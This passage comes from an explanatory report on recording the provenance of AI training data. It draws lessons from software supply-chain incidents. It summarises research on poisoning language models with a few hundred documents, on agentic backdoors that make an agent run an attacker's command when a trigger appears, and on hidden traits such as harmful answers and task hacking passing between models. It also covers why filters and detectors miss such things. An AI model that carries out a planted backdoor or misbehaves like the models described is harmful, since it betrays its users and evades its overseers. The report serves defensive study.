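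Exact search still misses paraphrases, but search by meaning is feasible at this scale. The K2 team built a service that searches 994 million documents and answers about 19 queries a second on one eight-GPU machine. The team used it to write new training data, but an auditor could use a similar service to look for reworded questions. An empty result would be weaker evidence than a hash-based proof that one exact file is absent, because the search could miss a match.

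### Claims that hazardous text was left out

Several AI companies say they filter hazardous material out of their pretraining data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that none of these companies had given precise details of what they removed, how much, by what method, or how they tested the result. The paper's own experiment shows what such a disclosure could contain.

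"Deep Ignorance" aimed to produce models that lacked certain biological knowledge, using a published set of fairly harmless questions as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. A program flagged every document with at least two terms from a blocklist, or 8.42% of the pretraining documents. The strict filter removed them all. In a milder version, a small language model reviewed the flagged documents for the final stage of training and cleared nearly half. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

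The team then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data. When it scored each possible answer separately, without showing the models the list of choices, the filtered models did about as well as chance. They were not noticeably worse than the unfiltered models at other subjects. They also substantially resisted fine-tuning meant to teach them the missing knowledge, through 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens.

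These scores are better evidence of whether the filtering worked than the filter's settings are. If many paraphrases or translations had slipped past the blocklist, the scores should have been higher. But a low score doesn't show that every hazardous document is absent, since a model may learn nothing from a document it trained on once. The filtered models could also answer questions when the prompt included a relevant passage, so filtering gives little protection if users can supply the text or connect the model to a search engine.

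O'Brien and colleagues withheld the text they had removed, as a precaution, so others cannot check it. There is a good reason to withhold it, since publishing it would give an attacker the best material for undoing the filter. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that a filtered model did worse than an unfiltered one on tests involving viral proteins, but that further training on the filtered-out data left no measurable gap. A trusted auditor could examine the removed text privately.

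### Why there is no patch

When a software library turns out to be faulty, customers can install a new version from its maintainers, but deleting a document from a corpus does nothing to the models that have already trained on it. Every later training step has built on the changes the document made to the weights, so the developer can't isolate and remove its contribution.

The reliable remedy is to retrain without the document. A developer with saved checkpoints and a fixed data order, like Reflection's for Beam, can restart from the last checkpoint before the document appeared. If there are k bad documents at random positions in the sequence, the share of the run it has to repeat is on average

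k ÷ (k + 1)

If bad documents are scattered at random through the training order, restarting from a checkpoint saved just before the first one means repeating, on average, half the run for one document, 91% for ten and 99.9% for a thousand. This helps with a single hijacked page but hardly at all with a problem like LAION's. The developer must then repeat the post-training, and everyone who fine-tuned the old model must decide whether to start again. In the meantime, the developer can block certain requests to a hosted model or switch it off, but can't do either to copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

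Unlearning methods adjust a finished model to try to stop it from using certain knowledge, so that it doesn't have to be retrained. So far they mostly seem to suppress the knowledge without erasing it. O'Brien and colleagues tested circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of chosen topics. It did about as well as filtering the pretraining data on ordinary tests, and it stopped models from using hazardous passages in a prompt, which filtering could not. But it quickly stopped working after fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text. Combining it with filtering gave better protection than either alone, although none of the defences tested withstood fine-tuning together with a relevant passage in the prompt.

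*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) compares filtering with an unlearning method called RMU, using medical knowledge as a stand-in for unwanted knowledge. In models with 1.8 billion parameters, an attacker needed 13 times as much text to undo the best filter as to undo RMU, and the advantage of filtering grew with model size. *DETER* (2026) tests suppressing medical knowledge during pretraining, in models of up to about a billion parameters. In the smallest, suppression made the knowledge harder to restore even without filtering, but combining it with filtering preserved more general ability. Filtering and suppression both require the developer to know which data is bad before training, whereas a developer that traces a hijacked page usually learns about it afterwards.

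## Harmful data that an accurate record does not reveal

Somebody has to identify bad data before anyone can remedy it. Planted text that nobody has identified can remain in a corpus even if the corpus's record is accurate and an auditor has replayed the whole training run. How serious this gap is depends partly on how much text an attacker has to plant.

### How few documents it takes

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. Researchers used to express the amount of poisoned data needed to plant one as a percentage of the corpus, such as 0.1%. At that rate, an attacker would have needed nearly 6 billion tokens to poison Olmo 3's final mix. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that an attack's success depended on the number of poisoned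 documents and hardly at all on their percentage of the corpus.

The study covered 72 models trained from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on corpora of 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. Each corpus had 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. These documents were meant to make the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise, a behaviour that is harmless and easy to measure. An attack succeeded if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50.

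The attack failed with 100 documents. With 250 it worked at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the corpus. That model saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest one but was no better protected, probably because the trigger appears nowhere else, so training on clean text doesn't change how the model responds to it.

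The same pattern held when the team resumed training an existing model, Pythia, with a trigger that switched its output from English to German. It also held in fine-tuning, where increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether the backdoors survive realistic post-training, and that they tested only simple behaviours. More complicated ones may need more documents. Further training on clean text also gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor. The number 250 may not hold at commercial scale, since Beam's training data was about 90 times larger than their largest corpus.

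An attacker who wants to make the whole model worse still needs a share of the corpus. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much poison raised a model's perplexity on clean text, and found roughly

relative increase in perplexity ≈ C × εᵃ

where ε is the poisoned share of the tokens, and C and a are fitted numbers that change with model size and training time. A developer would probably notice this kind of damage, because it shows up on ordinary tests. A backdoor doesn't.

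### Whether later training removes the poison

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a backdoor survives later training, which Souly and colleagues had left open, and they used a more dangerous behaviour. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then turned each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer. All the later training data was clean. When the trigger was text that could occur naturally in a user's request, the largest agent issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts, compared with 51.9% for the middle model and 13.1% for the smallest. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests.

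These results don't show that 250 documents would be enough for such an attack. A poison rate of 0.1% meant about 500,000 documents. With 2,500 documents and a rarer trigger, the largest agent issued the command on 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run. That rate is low, but it may be enough for an attacker who can try many times.

Other backdoors and biases are less durable. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), clean preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers, disabled a backdoor planted during fine-tuning. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, similar training lowered the success rate of the pretraining backdoor only from 92.0% to 91.3%.

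Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, planted a mild preference for one aircraft maker over its rival. Their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, favoured the chosen company 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did. After clean fine-tuning, the gap fell to 2.6 points. Larger models kept less of the preference, whereas in the work of Hu and colleagues larger models kept more of the backdoor. The type of behaviour planted may explain the difference, since ordinary chat training probably overwrites a general opinion about aircraft makers more easily than a response to a trigger it never contains.

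Carlini and colleagues had shown that outsiders could insert such text by buying expired domains or timing their edits to Wikipedia. Graf and colleagues also examined comments, which many other websites let strangers post. They estimated that about 0.13% of crawled pages could carry such a comment through the filters used for Olmo 3 and into the finished corpus. Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of the documents in that corpus, but the comparison is rough because the first figure is a share of crawled pages and the second a share of documents kept. They posted nothing on live sites, so their estimate doesn't account for spam protection that a stored copy of a page wouldn't show.

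A document-level record would give the correct address, fetch time and both hashes for each of these pages. It would also correctly name the clinic or newspaper the page came from, even though someone else had written the page's last paragraph.

### Reading a sample

An auditor with access to the corpus could read some of it. If k of the N documents are bad and the auditor reads n at random, each one has a chance of k/N of being bad, so

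chance of finding at least one ≈ 1 − e^(−nk/N)

The following table assumes 250 bad documents in a corpus of a billion. The average document in Olmo 3's mix has about 1,500 tokens and takes roughly five minutes to read.

| Documents read | Chance of finding at least one | Working years for one reader |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.5% | 5 |
| 1 million | 22% | 46 |
| 2.8 million | 50% | 130 |
| 12 million | 95% | 560 |

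For the 3.87 billion documents in Olmo 3's mix, even odds would require reading about 10.7 million.

Software can read much faster, but the formula assumes that the reader recognises every bad document they read. If the reader recognises only a fraction r of them, the exponent becomes −rnk/N. A reader who recognises one in ten must read 28 million documents for an even chance of finding a bad one, and a reader who recognises none will never find one.

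There is some evidence that automated readers are bad at finding harmful data. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested several anomaly detectors and an AI judge on a mix of 100 poisoned examples and 5,040 benign ones. The detectors could flag only 2% of the examples. Random selection would have caught about two of the poisoned ones, but most of the configurations caught none. The poisoned examples were well-written and on topic, whereas the abuse images in LAION-5B were recognisable to anyone who was allowed to look at them.

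A developer who scans the whole corpus doesn't have to catch every poisoned document to stop an attack. In the gibberish experiments, a filter that removed 60% of 250 poisoned documents would have left 100, which was too few for the attack to work. But an attacker who expects a filter can plant more. If the attacker planted 2,500, the filter would have to remove 96% of them to leave 100.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

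Data can also change a model's behaviour when nobody has planted anything in it and it contains no recognisably bad passage. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) described how one model can pass a trait to another through text that has no apparent connection with the trait. Fuller results appeared in *Nature* as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026).

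In the best-known experiment in "Subliminal Learning", researchers told GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, that it loved owls, and then asked it to continue lists of numbers. They discarded any reply that contained anything other than numbers, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 10,000 of the remaining replies. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before fine-tuning and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

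Worse traits passed on too. Fine-tuning on insecure computer code had unintentionally made one "teacher" model give hostile and harmful answers. The team had this model write number lists, then removed 34 numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666. The "student" model trained on the rest gave harmful answers to neutral questions about 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for students of harmless teachers. The team also had the teacher solve school maths problems, and kept only the solutions that were correct and that an AI judge rated benign. The student trained on these still gave harmful answers about 8% of the time.

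Cloud and colleagues looked for hidden references to the traits by reading common outputs and by using an AI judge, but neither method reliably found any. Models picked up the trait when they were trained on the examples, but not when they were shown them in a prompt.

The effect depended on the two models having the same base model, meaning the same weights before fine-tuning, or very similar ones. The paper proves a simple version of this for a teacher and student that start from identical weights. If the teacher has moved slightly towards some goal, a small training step in which the student imitates the teacher's output on any subject cannot move the student away from the teacher, and will almost always move it closer. This guarantee does not cover a student with different starting weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that an instruction such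 as "you love owls" shifts the teacher's internal activity in a certain direction, and that the student learns to reproduce that shift. The match is closest when both models represent things in the same way.

### How far this applies to pretraining

Researchers disagree about when the effect occurs. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) argues that it results from LoRA, a common way of fine-tuning with small adapters. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) disputes this. With 25,800 number lists from a teacher model that favored cats, a student model with the smallest adapter named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student whose weights could all change. But the effect also grew with more data and with penalties that kept the student close to its original weights. Training all the weights could pass on the trait, but it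 took orders of magnitude more examples.

Pretraining usually starts from random weights, so the new model doesn't share a base with any model that generated its training data. This should make the owl effect weak in pretraining, even if other models generated much of the corpus. The risk seems greater when a developer trains an existing model further on text from its earlier versions or from other models built on the same base, as companies often do.

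A different starting point doesn't fully protect a model. Feng and colleagues discuss a related effect, phantom transfer, in which the teacher answers ordinary questions and a filter removes every mention of the thing the teacher favours. The preference can still pass between unrelated models, apparently because the answers keep subtle traces of it, which people and AI judges can often spot. A pretraining corpus full of model-written prose, like K2-Horizon's, seems more exposed to phantom transfer than to hidden signals in numbers.

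Traits other than a fondness for animals can also pass between related models. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that a backdoor, a skill at counting letters and a tendency to hack tasks all transferred, though the results were sensitive to the exact set-up. *Mechanist* (2026) found a similar effect in an image model, which picked up a preference for bananas from a dataset that contained no bananas.

### Testing a dataset by training on it

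If reading a dataset doesn't reveal a hidden trait, an auditor could train a small model on it and see how the model behaves. This test would have caught the preference for owls, but *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) shows how it can fail.

In one experiment, Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, wrote 5,000 number lists for a user called Michael while under instructions to answer in German. The lists contained no German, and a student model trained on them never answered in German. A second student was trained on the same lists plus 100,000 similar ones that Qwen3-8B had written for other users without the German instructions. It replied in German to 72% of the prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

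Clarke and colleagues suggest that the first student couldn't tell whether the hidden signal went with Michael or with the number task. The clean lists settled the matter, because they had the same task without Michael and without the signal. In their simplified model, the share of the trait that the student shows when it sees the name is

L = 1 ÷ (1 + c/p + c/(a + q·m))

where p is the number of poisoned examples, m the number of clean ones, and q how closely the clean ones resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent the pull of the student's original behaviour. With the values they use for illustration (a = 50, c = 1,500), 5,000 poisoned examples alone give 3%, and adding 100,000 closely matched clean ones gives 76%. The formula doesn't explain everything, since one student learned the trait from poisoned examples alone once there were 50,000 of them.

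The effect also appeared with a more worrying behaviour. Student models trained only on examples of cheating, under a prompt that asked for cheating, gave harmful answers 6.7% of the time under that prompt. The rate rose to 15.7% when clean examples made up 80% of the data.

These were fine-tuning experiments on small models, and nobody has shown the effect in pretraining. In other experiments, adding clean data made no difference or weakened the poison. But a supplier could still test its dataset alone, find nothing and honestly certify it as safe, and a customer who mixed it with similar data could end up with a backdoored model. A certificate for one dataset therefore can't replace a test of the finished mixture.

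### Recording where synthetic data came from

An auditor could read all 10,000 number lists and find no sign of owls, but would know what to test for after learning which model wrote the lists and how its makers had set it up. Cloud and colleagues conclude that safety evaluations may need to examine the origins of models and data as well as behaviour. For synthetic data, the most useful part of a record may be the lineage, meaning the chain of models and source texts behind the data.

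A useful entry would need more detail than the name of the generating model, because names can be misleading. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o passed traits to each other, but GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 nano did not reliably do so. This is probably because the first two share a base and nano has a different one, which the researchers learned from an interview with an OpenAI developer. The name would not have helped in the owl experiment either, because the teacher was the ordinary GPT-4.1 nano with one extra instruction.

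| What to record | Why an auditor needs it |
|---|---|
| The generating model's exact version and base model | Traits pass most easily between models with the same base |
| Its instructions and any fine-tuning | These can give an ordinary model an unusual trait |
| Source texts, for rewrites and translations | The source may be poisoned, or the rewriting may have added errors |
| Models that filtered or ranked the data | A model can pass on a bias by choosing among existing texts |
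| The model being trained, and its base | The risk depends on how closely it is related to the teacher |

The row on filtering is based on logit-linear selection. In this method, a biased model scores pairs of existing answers without writing any itself, and the student trains on the pairs that best fit the bias. Feng and colleagues also studied this method and confirm that it can pass on the bias in preference training. It is unknown whether an ordinary quality filter could pass on a bias through a pretraining corpus, but developers know which filters they used, so recording them takes little effort.

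A careful author could put most of this in the G7's provenance element. The chain of provenance may include several models, because the generating model may itself have learned from another model's output. The chain will also have gaps, because a large but unknown amount of web text is unlabeled chatbot output, and a record of it can name only the website.

### Using the record to narrow the search

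The best argument for the record is that it becomes useful once somebody has a clue about what to look for. If users notice that a model behaves oddly after a certain phrase, a developer with a searchable corpus can trace the phrase to a website and a date.

A scan of the finished model can sometimes provide the clue. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a Microsoft scanner that doesn't need to know the trigger in advance flagged 36 of 41 poisoned models and none of 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 20%. The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) found phrases such as "you are now deployed" for a model whose trigger was a special marker containing the word "deployment". None of them set off the hidden behaviour, but they would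 have been good search terms.

Tests of a model's internal activity can also mislead. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines Gaperon-8B, which has a harmless trigger from pretraining that switches its output from English to French. When the trigger was present, such tests still classified the language as English through most of the later layers.

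Once investigators have found a few bad documents, the rest may be easier to find. *SAGE* (2026) describes a method that finds poisoned images by their similarity to known ones. Given two to five confirmed examples, the method found most of the several hundred poisoned images in its test datasets. Poisoned text may vary more than those images did, but with a record, investigators can also look for documents from the same website or the same week.

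The record can also help before anyone has a clue about which documents are bad, by showing which sources outsiders can edit. Graf and colleagues found comments on 3.4% of the crawled pages they sampled. Suppose the same share holds in a corpus of a billion documents and that all 250 bad ones are among those pages. The auditor can then sample from 34 million documents instead of a billion. An even chance of finding at least one bad document requires reading about 94,000 instead of 2.8 million, and reading a million gives near certainty. This works only if the attacker used comments, because documents planted on a purchased domain would be in the other 96.6%.

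The auditor would still have to recognise the bad documents, but the developer could reduce the risk without doing so. It could strip comments from pages, give less weight to sites where anyone can post anonymously, or compare copies of a page from different crawls and hold back text that has just appeared. Graf and colleagues propose versions of all three. Removing comments from news sites would probably do the model little harm. But few developers would accept removing everything that strangers can post, because that would include question-and-answer sites, discussion forums and Wikipedia.

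To do any of this from a record, the developer needs it to list who could edit each source, which none of the G7's ten dataset elements explicitly covers. Hu and colleagues want developers to treat the origin of pretraining data as part of an agent's security. But they consider checking the agent's actions more practical, because nobody can guarantee clean data. For example, developers can run the agent in an isolated environment and have a person approve risky commands.

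## What compromised software packages teach

A record helps most once somebody knows what to look for, and software companies have often been in that position. Their incidents show fairly well what people can learn from an inventory, a signature or a build attestation, and whether they learn it in time.

### Log4Shell and the search for a known flaw

Log4j, the library that contained the Log4Shell flaw, is free and used in thousands of other programs. Its volunteer maintainers accepted the faulty feature in 2013 through their normal process, and an engineer at Alibaba reported the flaw in November 2021. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, reported in its *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) that nobody had a full "customer list" for Log4j or a list of the products that contained it, so organisations had to search their own systems for it. One federal department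 spent 33,000 hours on its response, or about 18 years of work for one person.

Before November 2021, an SBOM would have listed Log4j correctly without giving anyone a reason to act. A signature on the library would also have been valid, because the maintainers had released that code. Once the flaw was public, a customer with SBOMs could have started from a list of affected products.

The Board found that the organisations that responded best already knew where they used Log4j. They also had technical staff and established procedures, so the inventory was not the only reason they responded well. Part of the 33,000 hours presumably went on installing fixes, which an inventory doesn't speed up. The Board recommended better SBOM tools and expected vulnerable copies of Log4j to stay in use for perhaps a decade or longer.

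### SolarWinds, XZ Utils and valid signatures

SolarWinds sells Orion, a program for monitoring computer networks. In 2019 attackers got into the system that built Orion, and in 2020 they added malicious code to several updates. SolarWinds signed the updates as usual, and about 18,000 customers received them. A customer who checked the signature learned, correctly, that the update came from SolarWinds. The security company FireEye found the code in December 2020, about nine months after the first malicious update, while investigating a break-in to its own network.

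A build attestation would probably have been no better than the signature, because the compromised build system would have issued it. Compiling the same source code again on a separate system would have been more useful, because the two programs would have differed. SolarWinds has since started building its software in parallel and comparing the results.

Comparing builds works only if the source code is trustworthy. One overworked volunteer maintained XZ Utils, a compression tool included in most versions of Linux, when a contributor using the name Jia Tan began to help in 2021. Jia Tan gradually earned the right to publish releases, and in February 2024 published one with a backdoor. The release had a valid signature because Jia Tan was authorized to sign it.

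Part of the malicious code was in the published archive but not in the public source code, so an independent build would have exposed it. Jia Tan could have avoided this by putting everything in the source. Reviewers might still have missed it, since another part was in a binary file that neither people nor tools could easily review, according to *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) from PyPI, the public registry for Python packages. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor after about five weeks because logins on a test machine had become slightly slow, before it had reached most Linux users.

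### What build attestations recorded

In December 2024 an attacker published four malicious versions of Ultralytics, a popular Python library for image recognition. The project normally published through an automated build, and PyPI stored a signed attestation for each release made this way. The attestations for the first two malicious versions accurately pointed to the project's usual build process. Investigators could therefore rule out an upload with a stolen key and concentrate on the source code and the build, where they found the problem. The other two versions had no attestations, because the attacker had uploaded them with an old key that the project hadn't cancelled.

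According to the security company Socket, Ultralytics' chief executive said the attack had bypassed PyPI's signing. An engineer at Trail of Bits, which had helped build the signing system, disagreed and pointed to the valid attestations. The engineer was right about the system, but people had still installed malware. Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024) reports that the first version was available for about 12 hours, the second for one hour and the third for about eight. The missing attestations should have been a clear warning, but installation tools didn't check for them. PyPI expects such attacks to become less effective once tools record where a package normally comes from.

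In May 2026, a larger attack hit TanStack, a family of libraries for building websites. Attackers published 84 malicious files across 42 of its packages on npm, the main registry for JavaScript. The malware then spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral. According to SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026), the TanStack attestations were valid and named the correct source code and build process. A customer who checked for the expected builder would have accepted the packages.

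SLSA's levels for build systems differ in whom the customer has to trust. At level 2, which npm's built-in attestations reach, the customer trusts every developer who can influence the build. At level 3, the customer trusts the platform's operator instead, because the platform has to isolate builds from one another and prevent them from accessing the signing identity. SLSA argues that a level 3 system would have stopped this attack, but it acknowledges that no level shows whether the code is what its makers intended. The malicious packages also left a trace outside the attestations, because both build runs that published them ended in failure. An automatic alert for runs that publish a package and then fail could have caught them within minutes.

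On 1 June 2026 an attacker used a Red Hat employee's account to publish malicious versions of at least 32 packages, again with valid attestations. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that the attacker had bypassed code review. SLSA's newer rules for source code include a record of whether somebody reviewed a change, so a customer who required that record could probably have rejected these packages. That requirement would have helped less against Jia Tan, who was entitled to approve changes. Malicious packages with valid attestations are no longer unusual. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reports another case from September.

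### Minutes or years

The npm attacks of 2025 introduced a different problem, speed. In September, a self-spreading program called Shai-Hulud began stealing publishing rights from developers who had installed an infected package and using them to infect the packages those developers maintained. CISA counted more than 500 compromised packages. Socket counted 834 in a second wave in November.

The August 2026 attacks also show how many packages an attacker can compromise through one person's account. Aikido's *Keyv and friends compromised in npm supply chain attack* traces malicious versions of nine packages to a single maintainer's GitHub account. A day later, Muncaster (2026), in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*, reported a worm in more than 400 packages.

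| Incident | Whom or what the customer was trusting | Signature or attestation | Time before somebody noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log4Shell | Volunteers who had made a mistake | Would have been valid | About eight years |
| SolarWinds | The vendor's build system | Valid | About nine months |
| XZ Utils | A maintainer who was the attacker | Valid | About five weeks |
| Ultralytics | The project's build system, then an old upload key | Valid for two versions, missing for two | About 12 hours at most for the first version |
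| TanStack | The project's build system | Valid | 20 to 26 minutes |

In each of these incidents, an accurate inventory would have listed the affected version and given no warning. The TanStack figure comes from Rescana's *TanStack npm Supply Chain Attack*, which adds that an outside researcher reported the attack and the maintainers marked the versions as unsafe within the hour. That was still too late for some users, including Grafana Labs, a monitoring software company that finished investigating its resulting breach on 27 May. Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) says the attackers reached its GitHub environment but not its customers' production systems. A company in this position needs an inventory to identify which of its projects used the bad versions, but by then the malware may already have run.

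Malicious code can go unnoticed for much longer in obscure packages than in popular ones, which many people watch. *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026) describes eight malicious packages that attackers had published since August 2023. According to *Malicious npm Packages Hit 40,000 Downloads as Advisory Gaps Persist* (eSecurity Planet, 2026), security advisories did not cover some threats. A customer with a perfect SBOM could have checked every package against those advisories and still missed a malicious one.

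### Whether SBOMs are accurate

Real SBOMs are far from perfect, partly because the tools that generate them disagree about what to include. In *Mind the Gap*, Prado, Boinot and colleagues (2026) ran three common tools on 2,050 JavaScript projects and 1,276 Rust ones and compared the results with each project's lockfile, where the package manager records the exact version of everything it installs.

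| Tool | Share of JavaScript packages found | Share of Rust packages found |
|---|---|---|
| cdxgen | 98.72% | 99.34% |
| Syft | 43.78% | 100% |
| Trivy | 32.71% | 83.85% |

The low JavaScript figures mostly come from a choice to leave out packages that only developers use, such as testing tools, although neither Syft nor Trivy does so consistently. In one project Syft listed all 2,249 packages that the finished product needed and none of the 4,930 development packages. That may be enough for a hospital that wants to know what is inside a product, but a security team tracing Shai-Hulud also needs the development packages, because the worm steals publishing credentials from the machines where developers run their tools.

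Prado and colleagues blame the standards, which explain in detail how to describe a package but not which packages belong on the list. CISA's 2026 rule that an SBOM should cover every component of the product may not settle this, since a testing tool is arguably not part of the product. The tools also left gaps that are harder to defend. None of the three ever filled in the supplier, and without a lockfile, Syft and Trivy produced an empty SBOM and cdxgen found only 3.2% of the Rust packages.

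The results are worse in languages with less uniform record-keeping. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap*, tested six tools on 3,287 projects in C/C++, Java and Python. On average, two tools agreed on about 8% of the packages in C/C++ projects, 13% in Java and 10% in Python. When the researchers repeated the test a year later with newer versions of the tools, the packages each tool listed matched its earlier output only about half the time. Every tool filled in all the fields its format requires, which Wang and colleagues call an "illusion of completeness", but fewer than 20% of the package licences were correct.

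Two tools using the same hash algorithm gave different hashes for what appeared to be the same file. The tools had no common rule for naming files or for how someone else could reproduce the hash. A hash of a training corpus has the same problem on a larger scale.

*Software Dark Matter* (2026) cites a study by Imtiaz and colleagues in which nine tools examined the same application and reported from 17 to 332 vulnerable dependencies. *Software Bill of Materials in Software Supply Chain Security* (2025), a research review, describes an evaluation in which no tool produced complete and accurate SBOMs across different kinds of project. It also cites work suggesting that attackers could manipulate an SBOM by exploiting how tools read project files.

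Still, a tool can be accurate even when other tools disagree with it. With a lockfile, cdxgen found nearly every component. An accurate SBOM seems quite achievable if each component was recorded as it was installed, and much less so if a tool has to work out the components later.

### Whether anybody uses them

There is much less evidence on use. Wang and colleagues cite a Linux Foundation survey in which 90% of 341 organisations were implementing or planning an SBOM strategy. That figure combines organisations that had started with those that only intended to, and it doesn't measure how many search the SBOMs they receive. *Software Transparency Is Changing* (Schleifer, November 2026) introduces an interview with Allan Friedman, an SBOM pioneer, on the premise that knowing what is inside software is "only the beginning". Published figures on how many customers found a vulnerable product through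 an SBOM before the vendor told them would be useful, but they are hard to find.

After SolarWinds, the US government began to require companies that sold software to federal agencies to sign a form stating that they followed certain secure development practices. The form was a promise about the company's general conduct, unlike a build attestation, which covers a particular file. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies, withdrew the requirement on 23 January 2026. OMB's *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026) calls the old process "unproven and burdensome". Agencies must still keep a complete inventory of their software and hardware, but each can now decide whether to ask suppliers for the form or an SBOM.

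*Software De-Simplified* (2026), a note to clients from the law firm Crowell & Moring, says the administration had already dropped a plan to write the form into federal purchasing rules. Some suppliers had minded the form less than OMB's wording suggests. Steve Lipner, who heads the software security industry group SAFECode, writes in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation* that the group didn't find the form especially burdensome and mainly objected that it covered only some of the recommended practices.

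OMB gives no figures for the cost of the form or its effect on security, so it is hard to tell whether agencies have lost much. A company could have signed it in good faith without knowing that its build system had been compromised. Losing SBOMs would matter more, because agencies can search them for the affected component when another vulnerability like Log4Shell appears, which they can't do with a signed form.

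### Where training data resembles software

Named datasets are the closest match to software packages. One account controls a dataset's name on a site such as Hugging Face, many people download the dataset, and other datasets build on it, as Proof-Pile-2 did on RedPajama. If an attacker stole that account and replaced the files, the usual software defences would apply almost unchanged. Developers could accept only files that match the hash of a version they had already examined, check who published any new version, and treat a missing attestation as a warning.

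Discovery can be just as late, even when the files are publicly available. LAION's list of images had been public for more than a year before Stanford reported the abuse material in it, and the eight npm packages that Arghire describes had accumulated over three years.

### Where the comparison fails

Software users choose packages by name, so an attacker who wants to reach many of them usually has to take over a package they already trust. Researchers at the data company Databricks studied about 5,400 malicious npm packages published between December 2025 and October 2026. Attackers had created most of these from scratch, but the 7% that were compromised legitimate packages accounted for over 99% of the recorded download exposure, according to EconoTimes' *Compromised npm packages account for most exposure in study*.

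A web crawler offers much less protection of this kind. Nobody chooses most of the pages it collects, and the model may train on any page that passes the filters, whether it came from a hospital or from a website set up last month. Jia Tan worked on XZ Utils for more than two years before publishing the backdoor, but a stranger can post a comment on a news site in a minute. The npm registry can cancel a publisher's account and require stronger logins, while a model developer has no such control over the millions of anonymous contributors to a corpus.

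Training text also seems to lack anything like software's shared databases of flaws and malicious packages, and building one would be difficult. Researchers can usually demonstrate a flaw in a program, and it is then a flaw for everyone who runs that program in the same way. Whether a text is harmful depends more on its use. A page of false dosing advice is dangerous in a medical assistant's training data but useful for training a misinformation detector. A database would also have to recognise copies, translations and rewrites. A modest first version could list websites known to have been hijacked, with the dates, and a developer could check that list against a domain-level record.

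Researchers can run a suspicious package in isolation to see whether it misbehaves, for example by contacting an unknown server. A poisoned document does nothing until a model trains on it, and even then its effect may depend on the rest of the training mixture, as Clarke and colleagues found. People are also less likely to discover the problem by accident. Many people could have noticed that XZ Utils had become slow, and one did. Often only one company trains on a private corpus, so its staff may be the only people who can connect a model's odd behaviour to the data.

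TanStack's users could return to an earlier version the same day an alarm was raised, whereas a developer with a poisoned model may have to retrain it. But model developers have more time before the harm occurs. An npm package can run on a customer's machine minutes after its release, while crawled text is often months old before it is used for training. The newest crawl behind Olmo 3, a 2025 model, dates from the end of 2024. Some software teams wait a few days before installing new versions so that researchers have time to find malware first, which works because security companies scan npm in the meantime. Model developers already have the delay, but they would have to arrange for someone to scan the crawled text.

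### Lessons that carry over

Developers should write the record while they build the corpus, as a package manager does with a lockfile. Nigel Douglas of the software company Cloudsmith made the same point about the G7 guidance in SecurityWeek's *G7 Countries Release AI SBOM Guidance*, warning that documentation added later "doesn't reconstruct origin". Late documentation is a bigger problem for text than for software, because a web page may have changed or vanished by the time anybody asks about it.

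The standards also need to define what the list covers before anyone makes it compulsory. The texts used to train a quality classifier are like the testing tool that Syft leaves out. A developer may use the classifier to choose billions of web pages, so whoever controls those texts can influence the corpus without adding any text to it. Honest developers might differ on whether to list them, and unless the rules settle this, readers will be unable to compare their records.

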